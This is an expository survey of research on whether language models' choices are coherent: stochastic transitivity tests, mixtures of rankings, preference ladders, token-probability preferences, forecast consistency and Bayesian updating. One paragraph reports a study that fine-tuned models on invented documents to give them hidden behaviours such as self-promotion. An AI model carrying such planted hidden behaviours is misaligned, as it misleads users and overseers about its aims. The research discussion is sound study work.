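An agent that violates the strong condition may also have a single ranking. Suppose B is a job, A is the same job with an extra £10 a year, and C is a different job that is about as good. An agent might choose A over B 99% of the time, B over C 51% of the time and A over C 52% of the time. The ranking A, B, C matches every majority choice, yet the strong condition requires the agent to choose A over C at least 99% of the time. The errors are correlated, because whatever leads the agent to overrate A on some occasion also leads it to overrate B.

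### Cycles that come from averaging

So far the agent has had one ranking and has made mistakes in applying it. It might instead have several rankings and answer from a different one each time. Suppose it holds each of these three a third of the time:

| Ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Yes | Yes | No |
| B, C, A | No | Yes | Yes |
| C, A, B | Yes | No | Yes |
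| Frequency | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The majority choices form a cycle, although every ranking is transitive and the agent never makes a mistake. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with one agent's changing rankings in place of voters. For this reason Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, recommend against using weak stochastic transitivity to test whether an individual is transitive. They test instead whether any mixture of rankings fits the frequencies. Every ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z, so a mixture must satisfy the *triangle inequality*

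pₓᵧ + pᵧ_z − pₓ_z ≤ 1.

The three rankings in the table just satisfy it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. For up to five options, these inequalities are also sufficient. With seven options, a complete list has 87,472 inequalities, so it is easier to search for a mixture directly with a linear programme.

Economists and psychologists use "random utility model" to mean either one ranking with independent errors or an arbitrary mixture of rankings. Only the model with one ranking has to satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

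Whether human preferences appear coherent has depended on the statistical test used. In a 1969 experiment, Amos Tversky reported that some people's choices between gambles were cyclic. A likelihood-ratio test compares how well the data fit with and without a hypothesis, but its usual reference distribution is wrong when the best estimate lies on the boundary of what the hypothesis allows. Regenwetter and colleagues recount that a 1985 reanalysis corrected for this and found only one of Tversky's violations statistically significant. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) addresses the same problem. In Regenwetter and colleagues' own experiment, the choices of 18 people over three sets of five gambles fitted a mixture of rankings, with about as many exceptions as chance would produce.

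But passing the mixture test does not prove that an agent is transitive. Suppose an agent's answers always form a cycle. Two-thirds of the time it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and the rest of the time it makes the three opposite choices. The frequencies are again 2/3 for each pair. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, uses nearly the same example to argue that researchers should record the pattern of answers to all three pairs within each block of trials, not just how often each option wins. Researchers can also estimate the error rate by asking about each pair twice within a block. If the agent has a fixed preference within a block and errs with probability e, it contradicts itself with probability 2e(1 − e), so a contradiction rate of 18% implies an error rate of 10%.

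### What passing a test is worth

An agent that chooses at random will often look transitive if there are few options. With three options there are three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of strict choices, and only the two cycles are intransitive.

| Options | Possible patterns | Transitive patterns | Chance that random choices are transitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
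| 5 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 7 | 2,097,152 | 5,040 | 0.24% |

The mixture test is somewhat stricter. Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that if each pair's frequency is a random number between 0 and 1, the frequencies fit a mixture of rankings 67% of the time with three options, 25% with four and 5% with five. A study that checks only separate sets of three options can therefore report a high pass rate for an agent with no preferences.

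Researchers also often judge a fitted utility by how well it predicts choices left out of the fit. High accuracy on these held-out choices shows that the utility is useful for prediction, but not that the agent is transitive. For example, suppose an agent chooses between pairs drawn from 48 options, which are ranked in 16 groups of three. It always prefers an option from a higher group to one from a lower group, but its choices within each group form a cycle. Only 48 of the 1,128 pairs lie within a group, so a utility that orders the groups correctly predicts about 96% of the choices even if it gets every pair within a group wrong and even though every option belongs to a cycle. Low accuracy doesn't show that an agent is intransitive either, because a transitive agent that is nearly indifferent between its options will also be hard to predict.

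*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of which films language models prefer, treats the two questions separately. Its design includes measuring predictive fit and counting the triples of films that form cycles. It compares this count with the numbers expected from coin tosses and from the fitted Bradley–Terry model. A count below the coin-toss number indicates some order in the choices, while a count above the fitted model's number indicates something beyond random error.

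### Whether one ranking explains language models' choices

Much work on AI preferences assumes one ranking with independent errors, as Mazeika and colleagues (2025) did when they fitted a Thurstone model to language models' choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption on seven fairly small open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. In each of four tasks, every model compared all pairs of 50 items. The models chose the funnier joke, the larger US city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should sacrifice. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on human moral judgements.

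The models' choices might look incoherent only because the models respond to the wording of a question, the order of the options or the labels on them. To reduce these effects, the researchers used four wordings, showed every pair in both orders and labelled the items with random letters. For the transitivity test, they ranked the items by their average share of wins. For each triple i, j, k in that ranking, they calculated how far pᵢₖ fell short of the larger of pᵢⱼ and pⱼₖ, counting zero if it did not, and averaged the results. To see how large a shortfall sampling error alone would produce, they simulated 1,000 sets of choices from a model in which a larger gap in average share of wins never lowers the higher-ranked item's chance of being chosen.

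In nearly all cases, the shortfall in the pooled data was too large for a single ranking with independent errors to explain. It remained statistically significant within every fixed combination of wording and order, for all 27 pairings of model and task that Chawla and colleagues report, so wording or order is unlikely to explain the result. The size of the effect varied widely. The typical excess over the simulations was 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

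The control for labels is weaker. In the published procedure, the program draws two letters for each pair and uses them in all of that pair's trials. A model biased towards the letter K would consistently favour whichever item carried it, and the favoured items would vary haphazardly from pair to pair. This bias alone could produce violations. The researchers did not repeat the test with the labels held fixed.

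Their explanation is that each model contains several rankings. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, in which the chance of choosing i over j is

pᵢⱼ = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) exp(θᵢₖ) / (exp(θᵢₖ) + exp(θⱼₖ))].

Here πₖ is the chance that the model answers from component k, which has its own utilities, and αₖ is the chance that it then picks an option at random. The table gives the *effective number of components*, which is 1 if one component has all the weight, 2 if two share it equally, and about 1.4 if they split it 90–10. An asterisk marks the four fits that did not converge properly.

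| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

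The highest counts are also uncertain. When the researchers tested their method on artificial data with known components, it recovered them well in most conditions, but less well when there were five of them, when they closely resembled one another, or when many choices were coin tosses.

To check that the extra components were not just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues repeatedly held out a fifth of the pairs and predicted the choices in them. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with or without coin-tossing, and its advantage was largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives. This is good evidence against a single Bradley–Terry utility in those tasks, but weaker evidence for several rankings, because the comparison did not include one ranking with correlated errors, like those of the agent choosing between jobs. The researchers acknowledge that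 their method can't distinguish several rankings from one ranking with correlated errors.

Eight of the fits in the table have an effective count of 1.00. A single component of this kind always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, yet all eight combinations failed the transitivity test. One of them, OLMo's choices about half-lives, had one of the largest excesses in the study. The mixture has therefore not captured whatever causes the violations in these cases.

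### Rankings of moral principles

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, used fewer options but stricter tests. For each of seven moral principles (authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity), they used six one-sentence stories about someone violating it. They grouped the stories into six blocks, from the most to the least severe, and had each model choose the morally worse story in all 21 pairs within each block. They showed every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each of five systems, or 60 in all. They read the probabilities that the model gave to answering "1" or "2" instead of asking repeatedly, which avoided sampling error. To do this, they had to switch off the models' reasoning, which might have changed the answers.

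They applied three tests to each set. Two check whether the model follows a single ranking in every pair, with a probability of at least 1/2 in one test and 9/10 in the other. The lower threshold amounts to weak stochastic transitivity. The third, the mixture test, uses a linear programme to check whether any weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduces the probabilities.

| System | One ranking, at least 1/2 | One ranking, at least 9/10 | Mixture of rankings |
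|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All systems | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

Random pairwise choices among seven options are transitive only 0.24% of the time, so 36 passes out of 60 is far more than chance would give. But most of the rankings were weak, and only GPT-5.2 often followed one decisively.

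Fewer sets fit a mixture of rankings than fit a single ranking, which is possible because a set can pass either test and fail the other. Probabilities of 0.6 for x over y, 0.6 for y over z and 0.4 for x over z fit a mixture but no single ranking. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.95 fit a single ranking very well but violate the triangle inequality, because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.95 is more than 1. The mixture test makes no allowance for error, so it can reject an agent that has one clear ranking and occasionally makes errors. Some of GPT-5.2's sets passed at the 9/10 threshold and still failed the mixture test. The low number of mixture passes is therefore not strong evidence of incoherence.

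The effect of presentation order is more troubling. Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of system and block. Gemini's two rankings in the fifth block are exact opposites except for the order of emotional care and liberty, so it favoured the same position both times in 20 of the 21 pairs. Both sets of choices nevertheless passed the test for a single ranking. Position alone can produce a perfect ranking. If an experimenter makes pairs from a fixed list and always shows the earlier item first, an agent that always picks the first option will reproduce the order of the list.

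When Wasson and colleagues averaged each system's 12 sets, every system except Llama passed both the mixture test and the test for a single ranking at the 1/2 threshold. The four that passed all put physical care first and loyalty last. The average rankings of DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok match none of the rankings they gave in individual sets, though GPT-5.2's matches its ranking in one block. The researchers conclude that averaging created a structure that was not there. That seems right for the mixture test, because averaging can turn a failure on this test into a pass but never the reverse. For example, a model that always picks the first option has an average of 1/2 for every pair, which fits an equal mixture of all the rankings.

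Their conclusion about the single-ranking test is more debatable. Averaging the two orders is also the usual way to cancel a bias towards one position, so it may reveal a preference that the bias had hidden. Averaging across blocks is harder to defend, because it combines answers about different stories. Even a stable ranking of the stories may reflect their severity rather than a ranking of principles, since people had rated the violations of physical care as more severe than those of loyalty in every block.

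### Several sets of values in one model

Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", whose answers combine several coherent points of view. When they fitted the mixture to people's answers in the Moral Machine, one component (59% of the weight) corresponded to a tendency to protect children and pregnant women, and another (26%) to protecting law-abiding people of high status. This picture is natural for human data, because the answers came from many people, who no doubt had different values.

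The same procedure also finds several components in tasks that don't involve values. OLMo has about twice as many for city populations as for moral dilemmas. DeepSeek-R1 ranks Denver third of the 50 cities in two of its components and 41st in the main one. The researchers attribute these components to persistent confusion about particular facts, and those in moral tasks to differences in values. They may be right, but the fit alone can't distinguish the two explanations. A model could also be confused about what a moral question means, so an observer needs other evidence before calling a component a set of values.

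The fit also uses only the number of times each item beats each other item. Birnbaum showed that such counts are compatible with an agent whose answers form a cycle every time. The mixture yields definite components because it assumes that each follows the Bradley–Terry formula, not because anyone has observed the model giving a series of answers from one ranking. The mixture also assumes that the agent selects a component afresh for every comparison. Finding a set of values that guided a whole conversation would be much more significant. An experimenter could look for one by asking about all the pairs within a conversation, although the model might then repeat its earlier answers merely to be consistent with them.

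If a model does have several rankings, fitting one utility can mislead an observer about its conditional preferences too. Suppose a model ranks money above reputation in 70% of its answers under one supposition and in 30% under another. It may have the same two rankings in both cases, and the supposition may change only how often it answers from each. An observer who assumes a single utility would have to explain the reversal as a change in beliefs.

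## Whether AI systems' rankings of outcomes fit one utility

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the best-known case that a single utility can describe a language model's choices. They also reported that the fit improves as models get larger, which would mean that models become more coherent as they become more capable. Later studies have challenged both claims.

### A utility for 500 outcomes

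The researchers assembled 500 short descriptions of states of the world, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" or "B". They presented the descriptions in both orders and usually asked ten times. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, a program chose which pairs to ask about, favouring pairs of outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

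They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which the random error can be larger for some outcomes than others. With unequal errors, choices based on a single ranking can violate strong stochastic transitivity, so the violations that Chawla and colleagues found do not rule this version out. For example, an AI system with small errors for A and B but large errors for C might choose A over B 99% of the time, B over C 51% of the time and A over C only 54% of the time.

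Mazeika and his co-authors calculated how firmly a model favours one option in a pair, on average, as a measure of completeness. Larger models scored higher. But firmness is different from completeness, since an agent that is indifferent between all 500 outcomes has a complete ranking and would score zero. A high score is also possible when an agent can't compare two outcomes and picks the longer description instead.

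To measure transitivity, the researchers sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often the choices formed a cycle. The rate fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices. This is good evidence that the choices have some order, but weaker evidence about close calls, since a kayak, $500,000 and an asteroid strike are easy to rank. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

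The lottery tests are more demanding. In the fitted model, the distance between two utilities depends on how reliably the AI model chooses one outcome over the other. In the theory of lotteries, it depends on which odds the agent would accept, and the two distances need not agree. If $100 has a fitted utility of 1 and $0 has −1, an even chance of each should have a utility of 0. The average error in such predictions shrank as AI models grew, including for events with unstated odds. For example, the utility of a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election should be an average of the utilities of victories by the individual candidates, as in Jeffrey's theory. For these events, the correlation between the error and an AI model's score on MMLU, a broad test of capability, was −0.68. However, an average is easy to match if the candidates' utilities are close together.

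The study came closest to testing conditional preferences with 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two possible endings. One starting state might lead to the good ending with a probability of 70%, and the other with a probability of 20%. The researchers checked whether the utility of each starting state matched the average value of the endings, weighted by these probabilities. The match was closer in larger models, and much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. But the researchers supplied the probabilities themselves, so the test does not show whether a model's own conditional beliefs obey the chain rule.

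The evidence therefore concerns one overall ranking. The researchers did not have any model rank the same outcomes first supposing one event and then supposing another, so risk invariance and dynamic consistency remain untested. They did find that GPT-4o's utilities barely changed when long software-engineering logs came before the question. But those logs were irrelevant to the outcomes, and risk invariance concerns news that bears on them.

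### Better and worse versions of the same outcome

Most of the 500 outcomes come in only one version. A model may have compared a kayak with a car, but not a leaky kayak with a sound one. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) turned some of these outcomes into ladders of seven versions, ordered from worst to best, with the original in the middle. They left out outcomes that don't get steadily better or worse, such as time spent on books, where more is not always better.

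Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the rungs, and human reviewers identified 35 ladders that needed revision. The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to audit 146 ladders. They kept the 100 ladders for which GPT-5.5 chose the better rung in at least 95% of direct comparisons, put all seven shuffled rungs in the intended order, and did not find serious fault with four or more of the six steps.

Each model compared every rung with 30 unrelated outcomes, ten times in each order. For each ladder and comparison outcome, this gives seven win rates, which should never fall as the rungs get better. The main score, *strict monotonicity*, is the percentage of these sequences in which the win rate never falls.

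| Model | No falls, reasoning off | No falls, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Across the study's 16 configurations, an average of 59.5% of sequences contained no fall. Yet when the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 91% to 99% of the time.

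A model can have a cycle rate below 1% and still do badly on ladders. Suppose it prefers a sound kayak to a leaky one, but chooses the leaky kayak over a museum ticket and the ticket over the sound kayak. These choices form a cycle. When two descriptions differ only in the kayak's condition, little else can influence the choice. When the alternative is a museum ticket, the topic and wording also matter, and they may matter more than a leak. If the model's choice between either kayak and the ticket is effectively a coin toss, this cycle will occur a quarter of the time, even if the model always picks the sound kayak over the leaky one. The overall cycle rate can still be low because three outcomes drawn at random from a varied list rarely include two versions of nearly the same thing.

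The failure rate, however, also includes sequences without cycles. A win rate that falls from 95% to 90% counts as a failure, although the model still usually chooses both rungs over the comparison outcome. Such a fall violates strong stochastic transitivity but not the weak version. The sequences are also not independent, because one oddly worded rung can lower the win rate against all 30 comparison outcomes and so make every sequence for its ladder fail.

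The score is too generous in another respect, because a sequence that never changes counts as a pass. A model that rejected every rung for the comparison outcome would score 100%. Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest score, but its average win rate hardly changes from the bottom rung to the top. Only 58% of its sequences have a statistically significant trend, the lowest figure in the study. A flat sequence may be reasonable, since no kayak is worth as much as a cure for cancer, but it can also mean that the model ignores the difference between the rungs. In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), eight models faced six kinds of trade-off between scoring points and a competing consideration, at varying intensities. Intensity was statistically significantly related to choice in only 23 of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off.

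Ajayi and colleagues checked that the rungs influence choices. On held-out comparisons, a simple statistical model predicted choices much better when given the actual rungs than when given shuffled ones. The failures therefore don't arise because the rungs generally have no effect, but their actual cause is less clear. Without reasoning, the average score was 68% for outcomes about life and species but 38% for those about personal freedom. The researchers suggest that models reproduce the moral disagreements in their training text, but these averages rest on only four and three ladders, respectively.

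### Preferences in token probabilities

Like Wasson and colleagues, Buchanan and Foster read choice probabilities directly in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), using seven open-weight models. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a *logit*, then converts the logits into probabilities. At the standard setting, if the logit for "A" is 2 higher than the logit for "B", the model is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to answer "A". For five proprietary models, Buchanan and Foster estimated the probabilities from repeated answers or used the provider's reported values.

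This is the Bradley–Terry formula with logits in place of utilities, but any model's logits would fit it, even those of a model that answered at random. The logits are evidence of a utility only if they are consistent across questions.

Buchanan and Foster asked models to choose among investments, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, and to answer with a single letter without reasoning first. Two of their six indices have names that could mislead. One of these, *completeness*, is the probability that the model answers with one of the permitted letters. Ten of the twelve models scored above 0.96, while Llama 3.1 70B gave almost a quarter of its probability to other tokens. The index measures whether a model follows the answer format, so a model that always answers "A" scores 1 even if it never compares the options.

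*Reflexivity* measures bias towards a label. The model chooses between two identical investments, and the index is

1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / [P(A) + P(B)].

If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the index is 0.2. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, so on average they gave one letter at least 95% of the probability.

Averaging over both orders to correct for this bias made the choices look much more orderly. Every model always favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.

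The models did worst when the researchers added a third investment that was clearly worse than the other two. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this should leave the odds between the original two unchanged. An index of 1 means no change, and the scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. For a single question, 0.12 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. But the odds can change without reversing the ranking, so a low score does not show that a model lacks a single utility. The index also tends to be lower for models with strong preferences. An extra percentage point of return multiplies Gemma's odds of choosing an investment by about 4.4, but Llama's by only 1.04. If adding the worse option affected each model as much as one point of return does, Gemma would score much lower.

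The researchers also fitted a utility of the form μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and a positive β indicates risk aversion. Every model had a positive β, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. For an investment with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, the fitted utility is 6.9 for Qwen and −1.4 for Ministral. For a safer investment with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, it is 4.6 for Qwen and 3.6 for Ministral. Qwen's utility therefore ranks the riskier investment higher, while Ministral's ranks the safer one higher. Each utility may describe its model well, but only for one kind of decision.

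### What forced choices hide

A model that must answer "A" or "B" may be indifferent, may have refused if it could, or may have no ranking of the two options. In Mazeika and colleagues' data, GPT-4o chose option A in either order when the options were $3,000 and a car, but it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. The researchers interpret "always A" as expressing indifference. When they counted such answers as a 50–50 split, the fitted utilities predicted choices better across a wide range of models. Buchanan and Foster's results support this interpretation, because most of the models they tested also defaulted to one letter when the options were identical.

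A gap in the ranking would look the same as indifference, though. Improving one option can distinguish the two, as it did for the firm choosing between batteries and fuel cells. If GPT-4o prefers $3,500 to $3,000 but still answers "A" in both orders when it compares $3,500 with the car, it can't be indifferent at both sums. It may be unable to compare the car with money in this range, or it may have a weak preference hidden by its bias towards "A". Logits could help to separate these explanations. If there is a hidden preference, the average difference between the two options' logits across both orders would shift as the sum increased, even if the chosen letter stayed the same.

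Another approach is to let the model decline to state a preference. *Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries far more than lives in others. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared the same 11 countries using two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair. They take this to mean that GPT-4o values the lives equally, but it could also be how the model avoids a question it has learned to treat as offensive. Offering a choice between saving one life in one country and two in another would help distinguish these explanations, since a model that values the lives equally should choose to save two.

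In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing 16 abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The models gave one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time. In concrete dilemmas, the rate varied more by family. Some Mistral models were neutral in nearly every case, while Llama models mostly still made a choice. "Depends" need not indicate incoherence, because whether privacy matters more than truthfulness may well vary with the situation, and a joint representation allows for that. A forced choice between abstract values makes the model fill in a situation, and the observer doesn't know which one.

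Even giving a model the option to decline does not reliably reveal gaps in its preferences. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models a description of someone's preferences and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. In a follow-up with two models, both answered correctly whenever the description settled which bundle the person would prefer. When it did not, they almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide". The test concerned someone else's preferences, but it suggests that a model's definite answer is weak evidence that the model has an underlying ranking. Conversely, Chawla and colleagues note that models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases or say that they are picking at random. How often a model declines therefore depends on the subject and the format as well as on gaps in its preferences.

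### Whether coherence grows with capability

AI systems' preferences have clearly become more coherent on the least demanding measures. Mazeika and his co-authors tested models ranging from around a billion parameters to GPT-4o, and preference cycles became much rarer over that range. Newer models have little room to improve on these measures. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the small Qwen3.5-9B scored 93.6% on held-out choices, slightly above the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 at 93.4%.

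The ladders leave more room for scores to differ, and the trend with scale is hard to find there. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60%, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that scale does not produce coherence. This slightly overstates their evidence, because they compare only three sizes within one family, and developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones. They also conclude that reasoning has a larger effect than scale. Reasoning considerably improved the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, but it lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score by almost nine points. All these systems are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

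Training can change the result even when a model's size stays the same. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) fitted Thurstone utilities to models' choices among 500 items and measured *decisiveness*, the average of |2P − 1|, where P is the fitted probability of choosing one item over another. A model that always chooses at random scores 0%, and one that always makes the same choice between any two items scores 100%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 84.8%, Qwen3 14B 65.3%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model with 284 billion parameters, 67.7%. Further training on invented documents, designed to give the models hidden behaviours such as self-promotion, roughly halved the scores of Llama and Qwen, to 41.6% and 33.4%, and reduced DeepSeek's to 56.8% in a single run.

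A drop in decisiveness after training could mean that a model's choices have started to form cycles or that the model has become indifferent. The fitted utilities are transitive by construction and cannot represent cycles, so the best fit moves the items closer together in either case. Counting cycles before and after training would distinguish the two.

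## Whether AI systems' beliefs and risky choices fit together

A model whose ranking of outcomes fits a single utility function may still lack a joint representation. That also requires the model to have coherent probabilities and to make choices that combine those probabilities with the utility function. Researchers have mostly studied models' beliefs and risky choices separately, and only a few have tested whether the two fit together.

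### Forecasts of related events

Suppose a forecaster gives a party a 0.5 chance of winning an election, a tax cut a 0.6 chance if the party wins, and the two together a 0.4 chance. By the chain rule, the last figure should be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A trader can exploit the error by making three bets with the forecaster, which together earn the trader £0.10 whatever happens. The trader sells the forecaster a £1 bet on both events for £0.40, buys a £1 bet on the tax cut for £0.60 (refunded if the party loses), and pays £0.30 for a bet that returns £0.60 if the party wins.

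Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues applied this check and nine others to language models from 2024 in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They took some questions from forecasting websites, generated others from news articles, and asked the model each question separately. Their score is the profit a trader could guarantee in a market that opens at the model's forecasts and adjusts its prices as the trader bets. A set of answers fails if it scores at least 0.01, which is roughly the score for giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. The score penalises errors near certainty more heavily than de Finetti's L does. For example, L is 0.05 for both the pair 0.5 and 0.6 and the pair 0.89 and 0.01, but the market score is about 0.01 for the first pair and 0.06 for the second.

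The table gives failure rates for o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| The same question in different words gets the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| An event is no more likely than something it implies | 27% | 18% |
| Chain rule for two events | 41% | 66% |
| Chain rule for three events | 30% | 54% |
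| The forecast for P is the average of the forecasts given Q and given not-Q, weighted by their probabilities | 47% | 45% |

The second row makes the others harder to interpret. A model that often changes its answer when only the wording changes will also often violate the chain rule, even if it has no particular difficulty with conditional probabilities.

Models that violated the two-event chain rule less also made more accurate forecasts. The correlation between the size of the violations and the Brier score (the average squared error of the forecasts) was 0.92 for the website questions and 0.71 for the news questions. For the check on an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. This difference may be partly because a forecaster can pass some checks without knowing anything. Always answering 50% satisfies the first, second and last checks in the table but fails the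 chain rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. Paleka and colleagues tested few models and acknowledge that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. When they used a program to make a model's forecasts more consistent on one check, the forecasts did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

Andrews cites a 2024 study by Zhu and Griffiths that had already found systematically incoherent probabilities in several families of models. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), Andrews and Sarkar later calculated the exact Dutch-book score for language models' forecasts of events based on stock returns. They found substantial incoherence, which increased when the events had richer logical relationships. Adding irrelevant details to the questions could increase the incoherence tenfold, so a model's score on one set of prompts may be a poor predictor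 of its score on another.

### Learning from evidence

The last check in the table concerns what a model would believe after receiving some news. A coherent agent's probability before the news must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have afterwards. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this condition by asking a model the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, showing it its earlier answers each time. If the model initially has a 60% chance of answering A, its chance of answering A on the tenth attempt must also be 60%, averaged over all the ways the first nine answers could turn out. A process with this property, at every step and after every history, is called a *martingale*.

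Llama 3.1 8B violated the condition on a test of common sense. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five answers that the model had given in separate runs greatly reduced the drift. Fine-tuning the model to avoid drift also reduced it, without making the answers less accurate.

Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary for a martingale but not sufficient. Even a true martingale would be weak evidence of a coherent belief about the question. A program that chose its first answer at random and then always copied a randomly chosen previous answer would satisfy the martingale condition exactly without using the question. The model's own answers contain no new information about the world, so this test does not show how the model responds to real evidence.

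Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a user, then sees which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user gives each feature a fixed weight that the model has to infer. The researchers compared the model's recommendations with those of a program that uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities it assigns to possible weights.

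In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) re-examined three versions of Gemma 2 9B from that study. The original model agreed with the Bayesian program only slightly more often than the one time in three expected by chance. A version trained on the users' actual choices agreed 69% of the time, and one trained on the program's recommendations agreed 84% of the time. Training on the users' choices was less effective even though they were the correct answers, probably because a choice often depends on weights that the evidence has not yet revealed, while the program's recommendation reflects only what the evidence supports.

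A model can be coherent without always agreeing with this program, because a Bayesian that started with different beliefs about users would sometimes recommend a different flight. Changing the order of the earlier rounds is a fairer test, because the user's weights never change and any Bayesian should reach the same beliefs in any order. Reordering the rounds did not significantly change how often either trained model agreed with the program, although individual recommendations could have changed without affecting the average. The study suggests that training can teach a model to follow Bayes' rule much more closely when it updates its beliefs, at least in one task. Andrews reports that Qiu and colleagues found that the improvement carried over to new tasks.

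### Choices between gambles

In 2023, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in four areas: risk, time, food, and sharing with others. Andrews reports that the model's average score on Afriat's efficiency index was above 0.997 in each area, higher than people's scores in similar experiments. But each task involved only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, which left less room for inconsistent choices than a richer test would. A high score also doesn't imply that a model's beliefs are coherent.

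In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether models satisfy the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to derive expected utility for lotteries with known odds. In each case, the model could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

| Axiom | What the model compared | What counted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The same two options in both orders | Changing its choice with the order, or saying it could not compare them |
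| Transitivity | All three pairs from a set of three options | Choices that form a cycle |
| Continuity | $20 for certain and a lottery over $30 and $10, with the chance of $30 rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points | Switching between the two more than once |
| Independence | Two lotteries, and then the same two after mixing each with a third | Reversing its choice after the mixing |

The models included small versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. Across families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more consistently than those that did not. Models without reasoning often failed even these basic requirements.

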